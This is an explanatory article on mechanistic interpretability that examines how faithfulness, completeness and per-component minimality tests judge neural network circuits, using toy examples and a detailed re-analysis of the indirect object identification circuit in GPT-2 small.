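# Per-component minimality tests and the non-uniqueness of neural network circuits

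## Circuits, knockouts and the criteria for judging them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Many of its findings are circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as an explanation of how the network does one task, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. They test this hypothesis by disabling parts of the network and measuring how well the rest still does the task.

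*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) sets out three criteria for such hypotheses. A good circuit is faithful (it does the task about as well as the whole network), complete (it leaves out nothing that the network uses for the task) and minimal (it contains nothing irrelevant). *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) still assesses its circuit by the same three criteria. Minimality is the troublesome one, because the standard test checks one component at a time, and a circuit can pass it while still containing parts that could be removed. Several rather different circuits can also fit the same task. Explaining these two problems requires exact definitions of faithfulness and completeness, which in turn require an exact definition of disabling a component.

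### Networks as graphs

A neural network computes its output through a long series of small operations, each of which takes the outputs of earlier ones as its input. These operations can be drawn as a graph in which each operation is a node and an edge connects two nodes when the output of one feeds the other. Researchers choose how much computation counts as one node. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the usual units are attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLP blocks, layers of ordinary neurons that process each position separately, but a node can also be a single neuron. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 units when divided into heads and blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when divided into neurons. The word "component" covers any of these units, as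 well as edges.

A transformer's graph is dense. Every head and block adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later head and block reads from that sum, so a head in layer 2 can directly influence one in layer 9. The number of candidate circuits is therefore huge, since a model with 144 attention heads has more than 10^43 subsets of heads.

The term "circuit" goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied image-recognition networks. Its circuits consisted of features (meaningful directions in a layer's activity, often single neurons) and the weighted connections between them. Wang and colleagues used the word more coarsely, for a subset C of the model's own components that someone proposes as the explanation of one behaviour. Most later work on language models follows them.

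### Knockouts

A subset of components cannot be run on its own. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) points out that a component inside the circuit may take input from one outside it, and that input still needs a value. Researchers therefore run the entire network and replace the output of every component outside the circuit with a stand-in value. This is called a knockout, or ablation. The components inside the circuit compute as usual on whatever inputs they receive.

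Knockouts commonly replace a component's output in one of three ways. A zero knockout replaces it with 0, a mean knockout with the component's average output over some reference set of inputs, and a resampling knockout with the component's output on a different input.

They can give different answers even in a small case. Suppose a component u feeds a unit that computes max(0, u − 3), and the unit's output is the task score. Over the reference inputs, u equals 2 half the time and 6 half the time, so its average is 4. On the input under study, u equals 6.

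| Knockout of u | Value in place of 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 4 | 1 |
| Resampling | 2 or 6, equally often | 0 or 3, average 1.5 |

Depending on the knockout, u accounts for all, two thirds or half of the score. The zero knockout does the most damage because it also removes the constant part of u, which the next unit needs to exceed its threshold. Wang and colleagues objected to zero because it is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average as a built-in offset. The mean knockout keeps the constant part and removes only what varies between inputs, but it inserts a 4, which u never produces. Resampling inserts only values that u does produce, though on other inputs.

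The choice of knockout can even determine which circuit counts as the true one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which outputs at each point in a text the share of the preceding characters that are "x". The program uses one edge into an attention head only for the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the edge looks dispensable. A zero knockout erases them, which makes the edge necessary. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit therefore depends on which knockout is used.

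### The indirect object task and the score F

The standard test case comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each that OpenAI released in 2019. In the task, called indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to finish a sentence with the right name. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should produce "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues generated the sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

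Their measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. A logit is the raw score that a language model computes for each possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. If the difference is positive, the correct name is more probable than the other, by a factor of e raised to the difference. GPT-2 small averages a difference of 3.56 over more than 100,000 sentences. At that value, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name is the more probable of the two in 99.3% of cases.

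For knockouts, they replaced activations with averages over a reference set that used the IOI templates with three unrelated names. The IOI sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the repetition that the task depends on. They also averaged within each template separately, so that a position holding the subject in one sentence would not be mixed with a position holding a verb in another. This kind of knockout keeps the grammatical information but removes the information about which name is which and which one is repeated.

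The performance of a set of components S, written **F(S)**, is the average task score when only the components in S run normally and all others are knocked out. For the whole model M, F(M) = 3.56. The value of F(S) also depends on the task, the score, the kind of knockout and the reference set, none of which appear in the notation. Nor does the notation show that, in the IOI work, the sets contain only attention heads (strictly, heads at particular word positions) and the MLP blocks always run. Wang and colleagues found that the model could not do the task at all with every MLP block after the first knocked out, so their circuit explains only what the heads contribute when the MLP blocks are working.

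### Faithfulness

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model, that is, if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the 26-head IOI circuit, this gap is 0.46, and the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference.

The size of the allowed gap is a matter of convention. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat faithfulness as a yes-or-no condition, met for instance when the error between the circuit's output and the model's stays below a chosen threshold. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful if its accuracy is at most a tolerance ε below the model's. This second criterion is one-sided, so a circuit that outperforms the model passes. Gao and Gao found that their final set of 189 heads, running alone, beat the intact model. The log-probability margin between the right and wrong labels rose by 0.89 from 0.55 in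 one condition and by 1.26 from 1.14 in another. Their circuit would easily pass a one-sided test on that margin, even though the absolute gap between it and the model is large.

F is also an average, so a circuit can match the model's F while differing from the model on individual sentences. If the model scored 3.56 on every sentence, and a circuit scored 6 on half of them and 1.12 on the other half, the gap would be zero. Miller and colleagues found a very wide spread between sentences for the IOI circuit and concluded that it matches the model on average but not on many single examples. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the gap on each example before averaging.

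The 87% also depends on the knockout method. When Miller and colleagues replaced the mean knockout with resampling, the score fell. When they knocked out edges instead of whole heads, it rose, and in the version closest to the circuit's own description the median was well above 100%. Li and Janson (2024) offer an explanation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. A stand-in value deletes information, as intended, but it can also add false information that disrupts later components. They searched for the constant that does the least harm to the IOI task. For the typical head or block, the loss under that constant was 11% of the loss under a zero knockout, 33% of that under a mean knockout and 18% of that under resampling. This suggests that most of the damage the usual methods measure comes from the stand-in. A badly chosen reference set can also make the test uninformative. When Gao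 and Gao averaged over ordinary text instead of matched prompts, their circuit kept none of the behaviour, and a random set of heads did no worse.

### Completeness

Even once the knockout method is chosen, faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit. A small example, adapted from Wang and colleagues, shows why. A network M has four components in two parallel chains, with a1 feeding a2 and b1 feeding b2. Either chain, if intact, is enough for the task, so F(S) = 1 if S contains both a1 and a2, or both b1 and b2, and F(S) = 0 otherwise.

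The circuit C = {a1, a2} is perfectly faithful, since F(C) = 1 = F(M), but it omits half of the network's mechanism. Anyone who relied on C to explain the network would wrongly expect the task to fail without a1, because C leaves out the b chain, which can still perform the task. Knocking out single components of the whole network does not reveal the omission, since F stays at 1 whichever component is removed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same observation that corrupting one of an OR gate's two inputs leaves the output unchanged.

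Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to produce exact duplicates of this kind, but it does produce partial redundancy. When they knocked out all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output of GPT-2 small, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads copied the name instead.

Their remedy was to compare the circuit with the model after removing the same components from both. A circuit is **complete** if, for every subset K of C, the gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small, where C∖K means C without the components in K. Faithfulness is the case where K is empty, so completeness is stricter. The single chain is not complete. With K = {a1}, the circuit is reduced to {a2} and scores 0, while the model still has {a2, b1, b2} and scores 1.

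Checking every K is rarely possible, since 26 heads already have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search that built up K one component at a time to make the gap as large as it could. The random subsets and classes produced only small gaps, but the greedy search found one of 3.09, which is 87% of the model's entire score. The IOI circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition. They also tested a cruder circuit that lacked the heads that take over after damage. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the IOI circuit's 0.46, but random subsets were enough to show that it was incomplete.

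Much recent work uses "completeness" for something weaker. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, knock out the entire circuit and compute (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅)), where F(∅) is the score with everything knocked out. A value of 0 is ideal because it means the rest of the network cannot do the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise equates completeness with a collapse in performance when the circuit is knocked out. This covers only the case K = C of the original definition, and the two can disagree. In the two-chain network, the circuit {a1, a2, b1} is faithful, and knocking it out leaves only b2, which scores 0, so it passes the weaker check. But knocking out K = {a1} reduces the circuit to {a2, b1}, which scores 0, while the model still has the b chain and scores 1, so the circuit is incomplete under Wang and colleagues'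 definition.

In the two-chain network, only the full set {a1, a2, b1, b2} is complete in their sense. A whole network is always complete, because when C = M the two sides of the comparison are identical for every K. Neither faithfulness nor completeness penalises a circuit for being too large. If we add a fifth component z whose output has no effect on the score, the circuits {a1, a2, b1, b2} and {a1, a2, b1, b2, z} are both faithful and complete, with all gaps exactly zero. Wang and colleagues introduced minimality to test whether a faithful and complete circuit contains unnecessary components like z.

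## What the minimality test asks of each component

Wang and colleagues test a component by knocking out other parts of the circuit before removing it, so that no backup can hide its effect. Removing only the component under test could make a working component look unnecessary. In the two-chain network, removing only b1 would leave performance unchanged, just as removing the idle z would, because the a chain can do the task without b1.

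Let v be a component of a circuit C, and let K be a knockout set drawn from the rest of the circuit, so that K ⊆ C∖{v}. The **minimality score** of v for this K is

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|,

which is the absolute change in performance from removing v once K is already gone. The circuit passes the **minimality test** if every component v has a high score for at least one K. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, use the same definition for circuits in versions of GPT-2 small that they had trained further on IOI sentences.

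The definition sets no threshold for the score. Wang and colleagues express scores as percentages of F(M) and count 1% as a nontrivial effect. The score is an absolute change, so a component can pass whether removing it raises or lowers performance.

Components outside C stay knocked out throughout the test. Both terms of the score are therefore performances of subsets of C, and the whole model's performance is used only to scale the score. A circuit that does the task badly can still pass, so faithfulness must be checked separately.

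### One knockout set for each component

Writing t for the smallest score that counts as high, the test is:

for every v ∈ C, there is a K ⊆ C∖{v} with |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| ≥ t.

Because K comes after v in this statement, each component can have its own knockout set K, and one is enough. A component can therefore pass even if it scores zero for all but one knockout set.

Reversing the order, so that a single K must serve for every v, would give a much stricter test. Because K must leave out the component under test, this K would have to be empty, and the test would consist of removing one component at a time from the intact circuit. If "high" means large enough to make a faithful circuit unfaithful, the circuits that pass are the locally minimal ones, which become unfaithful when any single component is removed.

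One successful K is enough to show that a component v passes, but v fails only if its score is low for every K, and C∖{v} has 2^(|C|−1) subsets. The IOI circuit has 26 heads, so each head has 2^25 = 33,554,432 possible knockout sets. Failing to find a successful K among a few hundred of them is very weak evidence that the head fails. An exhaustive search can reuse some computation across heads, because each score is the difference between two values of F and the same value can appear in the scores of several heads.

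### The test on the two-chain network

Take the circuit C = {a1, a2, b1, b2}, where F is 1 if at least one chain is intact and 0 otherwise. The component a1 has eight possible knockout sets:

| K | Left in the circuit | F with a1 | F without a1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | a1, a2, b1, b2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {b1} | a1, a2, b2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {b2} | a1, a2, b1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {b1, b2} | a1, a2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
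| {a2} | a1, b1, b2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {a2, b1} | a1, b2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {a2, b2} | a1, b1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {a2, b1, b2} | a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When K is empty, removing a1 has no effect, and by symmetry the same is true of the other three components. When K = {b1, b2}, the choice Wang and colleagues make in their version of the example, only the a chain remains, and a1 and a2 each score 1. Knocking out the a chain instead gives b1 and b2 the same score, so the four-component circuit passes the test.

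Knocking out too much can also hide an effect. If K contains a2, a1 scores 0, because a1 can only influence the output through a2. To reveal a1's effect, K must break the b chain and leave the rest of the a chain intact.

The circuits {a1, a2} and {b1, b2} also pass. For each, K can be empty, since removing either component lowers F from 1 to 0. Three different circuits therefore pass the same test on the same network, and two of them share no components. The test gives no reason to prefer any of them. Completeness favours the four-component circuit and small size favours a single chain, but neither criterion is part of the test.

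The minimality test rules out some circuits. In {a1, a2, b1}, b1 has four knockout sets and scores 0 for all of them, because b2 is outside the circuit and so is always knocked out. If z is added to the four-component circuit, z scores 0 for all 16 of its knockout sets.

Whether a component passes depends on the rest of the circuit, since b1 passes only when b2 is also included. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, interpret the criterion differently. They study small sets of parameters that predict the next word from the current word alone, and they call a parameter relevant if changing it affects the behaviour under at least one ablation of the whole model. They call a circuit minimal if it contains only relevant parameters. Under this definition {a1, a2, b1} is minimal, since b1 matters in the whole network once a1 is knocked out. The circuit {a1} is also minimal, although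 it cannot do the task.

Any component that passes Wang and colleagues' test with a nonzero score is also relevant in Chang and Bergen's sense, because C∖K is an ablated version of the model. But a component that is relevant in that sense may not pass Wang and colleagues' test. Researchers who claim that a circuit is minimal should therefore state whether they drew the knockout sets from the circuit or from the whole network.

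### What an exact failure means

Suppose that v has a score of exactly zero for every K. As K runs through all the subsets of C∖{v}, so does the set of components that remain beside v. An exact failure therefore means that

F(S∪{v}) = F(S) for every S ⊆ C∖{v}.

Adding v never changes the performance of any combination of the other components.

A component that fails the minimality test exactly is what game theorists call a null player. In a cooperative game, every coalition of players earns some amount, and a null player never changes what a coalition earns by joining it. Here the players are the components, and coalition S earns F(S). A player that helps some coalitions and harms others equally can have an average contribution of zero without being null. Such a component can still pass the minimality test, because the test uses absolute changes and requires only one large change.

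For Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, the counterpart of a null player is an irrelevant variable. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with four inputs that outputs 1 if at least two of the first three inputs are 1. The fourth input never changes the output, but each of the first three does when exactly one of the other two is 1. If these inputs were components, the first three would pass the test, even though any one of them can be removed from the full set without changing the output.

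Components that fail the test exactly, scoring zero for every K, can all be removed together without changing F. Removing them one at a time changes F at each step by the minimality score of the component removed, with those already removed as K, and each of these scores is zero. In real measurements, scores are small but rarely zero, and the same argument limits the total change. If ten components each score below 1% of F(M) for every K, removing all ten changes performance by less than 10% of F(M). That might still be too much to ignore, so components that are negligible individually are not necessarily safe to delete together.

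### Passing means belonging to some minimal circuit

The two chains that make up the four-component circuit are each subset-minimal, meaning that each is faithful and contains no smaller faithful circuit. This is an instance of a general rule. The derivation below uses little more than Wang and colleagues' definition, but it is not their own.

Suppose a set of components is faithful if its F is at least a fixed threshold θ, and that faithfulness is monotone, so adding components never makes a faithful set unfaithful. A component v passes if there is a K for which C∖K is faithful and C∖(K∪{v}) is not. (An absolute score would also count a change from unfaithful to faithful, but under monotonicity removing v cannot cause one.) Then v passes exactly when it belongs to at least one subset-minimal circuit inside C.

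Suppose v belongs to such a circuit S. Let K be everything in C that is not in S. Then C∖K is S, which is faithful. Removing v as well leaves S∖{v}, which is unfaithful because S contains no smaller faithful circuit. So v passes the test. This half of the proof does not use monotonicity.

Now suppose that v passes, and let T = C∖K be the faithful set that becomes unfaithful without v. Let S be a faithful subset of T with the fewest components, which makes S subset-minimal. If S did not contain v, it would be a subset of T∖{v}, and T∖{v} would be faithful by monotonicity. But T∖{v} is unfaithful, so S must contain v.

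Only the second half needs monotonicity. Without monotonicity, a component can pass the test and still belong to no subset-minimal circuit. Huang and colleagues prove a slightly stronger form of the second half for the input features of a classifier. For circuits, this means that v belongs to every subset-minimal circuit inside T. The argument above shows why, since it works for any subset-minimal S in T.

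Applying the claim to every component shows that **C passes exactly when it is the union of the subset-minimal circuits inside it.** The four-component circuit passes because it is the union of two chains, and {a1, a2} passes because it is a single chain. The circuit {a1, a2, b1} fails because its only subset-minimal circuit is {a1, a2}, which leaves out b1.

*Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) proves the same kind of result for conclusions that a database system derives from stored facts by fixed rules. Deleting a fact can remove a conclusion, sometimes only after other facts have been deleted without removing it. The paper proves that a fact can have this effect exactly when it belongs to a minimal set of facts sufficient for the conclusion. The proof has the same two halves, and one of them again relies on monotonicity. Monotonicity is guaranteed for these databases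 because adding facts never cancels a conclusion under their rules, but it is not guaranteed for circuits.

A component can pass the test without belonging to any smallest circuit, as one of the paper's examples shows. Five one-way roads run from s to a, a to t, s to b, b to t, and a to b, and the conclusion is that t can be reached from s. The three minimal routes are s to a to t, s to b to t, and s to a to b to t. The road from a to b is only on the third route, which uses three roads while the others use two. It still passes, because if the roads from a to t and from s to b are closed, t cannot be reached without it.

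A union can also contain a very large number of minimal circuits. The same paper constructs a road network with layers of two towns between s and t, and a road from each town to every town in the next layer. With 10 layers, there are 40 roads and 2^10 = 1,024 minimal routes of 11 roads each. All 40 roads pass the minimality test. If these roads were the edges of a circuit, the full 40-edge circuit would pass, even though 11 edges would be enough and could be chosen in 1,024 ways.

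In a worse case, a circuit of 26 components could be faithful exactly when at least 13 of them run. Every set of 13 would then be subset-minimal, so there would be 10,400,600 minimal circuits, the most that 26 components allow. Every component would still pass the minimality test.

If adding components never lowers F, the minimality score in the graded test that researchers use is the width of a range of thresholds at which v belongs to some subset-minimal circuit. Suppose that removing v after K reduces F from 1.0 to 0.2. For every threshold above 0.2 and up to 1.0, C∖K is faithful and C∖(K∪{v}) is not, so v belongs to some subset-minimal circuit at each of those thresholds. The width of this range is the score, 0.8. A high score can still come from a range of low thresholds. If the whole model scores 3.56, both 1.0 and 0.2 are far below any sensible standard of faithfulness, and the test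 has shown only that v matters in a circuit that was already badly damaged. Several of the knockout sets that Wang and colleagues used damaged the circuit in this way before v was removed.

Completeness would remove the choice between unions. Suppose again that adding components never lowers F, and that C is exactly complete, so F(C∖K) = F(M∖K) for every K ⊆ C. Then each subset of C performs the same with all of the outside components as with none of them. Adding only some of them cannot change F either, because the result must lie between these two equal values. Every component outside C is therefore a null player in the whole network. If C also passes the minimality test with nonzero scores, no component inside it is a null player, so C must be the set of all non-null components, which is unique for a given network. In the two-chain network, this set is {a1, a2, b1, b2}, whether or not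 the model also contains z.

Under this assumption, minimality would single out one circuit if combined with exact completeness, but not if combined with faithfulness. The IOI circuit is incomplete, so the uniqueness argument does not apply to it. Chang and Bergen say their subnetworks are not necessarily complete either, because other parameters might reproduce the same predictions.

### Relevant components and necessary ones

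Wang and colleagues introduce the test to check that each component is "actually necessary". Research on formal explanations, which seeks provable reasons for a classifier's predictions, defines "necessary" more narrowly. Huang and colleagues consider the subset-minimal sets of input features whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one of these sets, *necessary* if it belongs to all of them, and *irrelevant* if it belongs to none. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call an irrelevant feature redundant, and define it equivalently as one that can be removed from any sufficient set while leaving the set sufficient.

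Under a monotone standard, the minimality test checks whether a component is relevant. The check for necessity is simpler because K is empty. A component is necessary within C if removing it alone makes C unfaithful.

| Circuit | Relevant | Necessary | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, a2} | a1, a2 | a1, a2 | none |
| {a1, a2, b1} | a1, a2 | a1, a2 | b1 |
| {a1, a2, b1, b2} | a1, a2, b1, b2 | none | none |
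| {a1, a2, b1, b2, z} | a1, a2, b1, b2 | none | z |

The four-component circuit passes the minimality test even though none of its components is necessary in the ordinary sense, since any one of them, or a whole chain, can be removed without any loss of performance. "Relevant" is a much better word for what the test establishes about each component.

The parallel with input features is limited because sufficiency is monotone by definition for features, but not necessarily for circuits. A set of features is sufficient only if the prediction stays the same for every possible value of the remaining features. Fixing more features only narrows those possibilities, so the larger set is still sufficient. A circuit only has to work when the components outside it take the particular values supplied by the knockout, so restoring one of those components to its normal value might help or harm.

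The difference also affects uniqueness. Bassan and colleagues show that a single prediction can have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets of features, but that only one minimal set is sufficient for every input. A circuit may not be unique even when it is tested on a whole task rather than on one sentence. The two chains share no component, yet each can be faithful on every input of the task with the other knocked out. This cannot happen with features, because any two sets that are sufficient for every input must overlap.

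Plain relevance doesn't measure how many other components must be removed before a given component matters. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010) defined such a measure for database facts in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*. They adapted Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation to ask which facts cause an answer to a query. A fact is a cause if some set of other facts can be deleted without losing the answer, but deleting the fact as well removes the answer. They call that set a contingency, and it corresponds to K. The fact's *responsibility* is 1/(1 + the size of the smallest contingency), or 0 if it is not a cause.

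In one example, a search for the genres of films by directors named Burton, meant to find Tim Burton's work, unexpectedly returned "Musical". *Sweeney Todd* has a responsibility of 1/3 for this answer because two other directors named Burton had also made musicals, and both have to be deleted before the answer depends on *Sweeney Todd*.

In circuits, the same measure distinguishes cases that the minimality test does not. In {a1, a2}, each component has a responsibility of 1, because K can be empty. In the four-component circuit, each has a responsibility of 1/2, because one component of the other chain must be removed first. In the road example, the road from s to a has a responsibility of 1/2, and the connecting road from a to b has 1/3, because it matters only after two other roads are closed. A faithful circuit in which every component has a responsibility of 1 is locally minimal. Reporting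 the size of the smallest successful K with each minimality score would show which components the intact circuit depends on and which are backups.

Finding that smallest K, or even any K, can be difficult. Huang and colleagues show that checking whether a feature is necessary takes only one sufficiency test, run on all the other features. Checking whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for classifiers whose output never falls when an input rises, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Meliou and colleagues found an efficient method for simple database queries, where the length of the query limits how many facts a minimal explanation can contain. Nothing comparable limits the size of a language model's subset-minimal circuits.

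## The test applied to published circuits

Wang and colleagues applied the test to their own IOI circuit, and all 26 heads passed. An appendix table lists the knockout set K for each head and the circuit's performance before and after they removed the head. The minimality scores range from about 1% to 37% of the whole model's logit difference. The meaning of each pass depends on the K used, and the table contains several quite different cases.

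### The seven classes of heads

Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with layers and heads both counted from 0. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has already occurred. The induction heads produce the same signal by another route, using previous token heads that copy information about "John" to the word after its first occurrence. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

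Two negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong. The last eight heads are backup name movers, which normally do little but take over the copying when the name movers are removed.

The table gives each head's minimality score in brackets, as a percentage of F(M) = 3.56.

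| Class | Heads and scores (%) | Knockout set K |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1 (37), 0.10 (30), 3.0 (13) | The other two in the class |
| Previous token | 4.11 (27), 2.2 (12) | The other one |
| Induction | 5.5 (32), 6.9 (14) | The other three in the class |
| Induction | 5.9 (21), 5.8 (7) | Both negative name movers |
| S-inhibition | 8.10 (22), 7.9 (19), 8.6 (17), 7.3 (5) | The other three in the class |
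| Name mover | 9.9 (10), 10.0 (10), 9.6 (6) | Empty; {9.9}; {9.9, 10.0} |
| Negative name mover | 10.7 (26), 11.10 (22) | The other one |
| Backup name mover | 11.2 (12), 10.6 (6), 10.10 (6), 10.2 (4), 9.7 (4), 10.1 (3) | The name movers and some other backups |
| Backup name mover | 11.9 (1), 9.0 (1) | All name movers and negative heads |

Head 0.1 has the highest minimality score. With the other two duplicate token heads knocked out, the circuit scores 1.90. Removing 0.1 as well lowers this to 0.60, so the minimality score is 1.30, or 37% of 3.56. The rows for 0.10 and 3.0 also end at 0.60, because all three duplicate token heads have been removed. They start from 1.66 and 1.05, the circuit's scores when 0.10 or 3.0 is the only duplicate token head left.

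K makes little difference for the previous token heads. The intact circuit scores 2.62, as shown in the row for 9.9, where K is empty. Removing 4.11 from the intact circuit lowers the score by 0.87, and removing it when 2.2 is already gone lowers the score by 0.97. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 would both pass with an empty K.

The test of the S-inhibition heads starts from a badly damaged circuit. When 7.3 is the only one of these heads left, the circuit scores 0.43, which is 12% of the model's score, and removing 7.3 lowers it to 0.24. For 14 of the 26 heads, removing K alone brings the circuit below half of the model's score, so passing the test is weak evidence that the working circuit relies on them.

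Wang and colleagues found that using a head's own class as K, the set to knock out, gave a reasonable score for most heads, but some needed a more careful choice. For the induction heads 5.9 and 5.8, they knocked out the two negative name movers instead. This raises the circuit's score to 4.07, above the whole model's, and then removing 5.9 as well lowers it to 3.33.

Head 9.6 is one of the three heads that contribute most directly to the correct answer in the intact model. But when 9.9 and 10.0 have already been removed as the set K, removing 9.6 raises the circuit's score from 1.91 to 2.11. Head 9.6 still passes with this K because the minimality score is an absolute value. If the test counted only losses, 9.6 would need a different K to pass.

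Compensation probably caused the rise. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers in the whole model, the backup heads became the main contributors to the answer and the negative heads counteracted it less. One negative head, 10.7, began to contribute to the answer.

The negative heads also pass, because the score rises without them, from 3.13 and 3.27 to 4.07. This fits the explanation, since these heads normally lower the score. The rises also show that F is not monotone for this circuit. Under a monotone standard, any head that passes would belong to some subset-minimal circuit, but here it need not.

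The table and the main text also give different values for the intact circuit. The main text reports a gap of 0.46 between the circuit and the model, which makes F(C) = 3.10. The table's value of 2.62 implies a gap of 0.94. Wang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy of 0.48, which is larger than 15 of the 26 minimality scores. The scores are unaffected if the discrepancy shifts both values in a row equally, but the table has no error bars that could show whether it does.

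### Backup heads and the naive circuit

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out the three they knew of, saw that the model still did the task, and searched again for heads that directly affect the output. They kept the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. They also say that the exact choice does not significantly change the circuit's behaviour. If so, circuits with other backup heads would work about as well, and the minimality test gives no reason to prefer these eight.

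Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the subject, "John", and copies it, while head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which favours networks that still work when parts are missing.

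A backup head contributes little while the name movers are working, so removing it from the intact circuit would probably change very little. K therefore has to contain the name movers, and often other backups that could fill in. For six of the eight heads, Wang and colleagues built K cumulatively. They started by knocking out the three name movers, which leaves a score of 2.11, and then removed one backup after another.

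| Head removed | Heads in K | F before | F after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 3 | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.23 |
| 10.6 | 4 | 1.88 | 1.65 | 0.23 |
| 10.2 | 5 | 1.65 | 1.49 | 0.16 |
| 10.1 | 6 | 1.49 | 1.37 | 0.12 |
| 11.2 | 7 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 9.7 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

The six removals caused a total loss of 1.30, and removing them in a different order could divide that loss differently. Head 11.2 has the highest score of the six even though it mostly copied the wrong name in the undamaged model, so it may be useful here because of the damage.

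Heads 9.0 and 11.9 have an even larger K. The table lists it as all name movers and negative heads, which seems to mean the three name movers, the two negative heads and the other seven backups, 12 heads in total. Without K, the circuit scores 0.45, and also removing 9.0 lowers this to 0.41, a difference of about 1% of the model's score.

A method that ranks components by their importance in the intact model can easily overlook backups. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained GPT-2 small further so that it could do the IOI task through as few connections as possible. The resulting circuit kept all three name movers but dropped three of the eight backups. Senthil Kumar offers the same explanation, that such rankings may give these heads little weight.

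Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a cruder one they call "naive", which has no backup or negative heads and only two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. The naive circuit has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, but a smaller faithfulness gap (0.1 against 0.46). The full circuit passes the minimality test even though half of its heads, run alone, come closer to the model's score. The naive circuit probably comes closer partly because the negative heads lower the score, so leaving them out makes up for the loss of other heads.

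The argument for the larger circuit is that its 13 additional heads make it more complete, but this holds only under the milder checks. Random knockout sets were enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, whereas the greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

### Thresholds and the search for K

The threshold of 1% has no stated justification, and Wang and colleagues do not report what an irrelevant head would score on the same test. The two weakest heads are right at the limit. Because the table rounds to two decimal places, a fall from 0.45 to 0.41 could be anything from 0.03 to 0.05, or 0.8% to 1.4% of the model's score. With the knockout sets in the table, a higher threshold would change the result:

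| Threshold (% of F(M)) | Heads that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 15 |

The five heads that fail at 5% are all backups. The counts of passing heads are lower bounds, since a head that fails with one K might pass with another.

Choosing a threshold for finding a circuit's heads involves similar judgement. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a search for the heads that the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model uses when examples such as "1+1=3" show that every sum should be one too high. The researchers set a cut-off of 2%. One head reached 2.12%, but its attention pattern did not fit the roles they expected, and they attributed the result to noise.

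Being free to choose K biases the test towards passing, because the score used is the largest of many noisy measurements. Suppose a head helps on some sentences and harms on others, so that its true score is zero for every K, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5% of F(M). A single measurement would then exceed 1% of F(M) in absolute value about 5% of the time. If the errors were independent, the largest of 20 measurements would exceed that threshold about 61% of the time, and the largest of 100 about 99% of the time. Errors measured on the same sentences are correlated, so the real bias would be smaller, but searching over many sets still makes a pass more likely.

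Wang and colleagues mostly used whole classes as knockout sets, which limits the freedom to choose the knockout set K. When a class did not give a good score, they chose another set, and they don't report how many sets they tried. One precaution would be to choose K on one sample of sentences and measure the score on another. Gao and Gao did something similar when they selected groups of heads on one set of prompts and tested them on a new set. Another precaution would be to add random heads to the circuit and run the same search on them, to see how high an irrelevant head can score.

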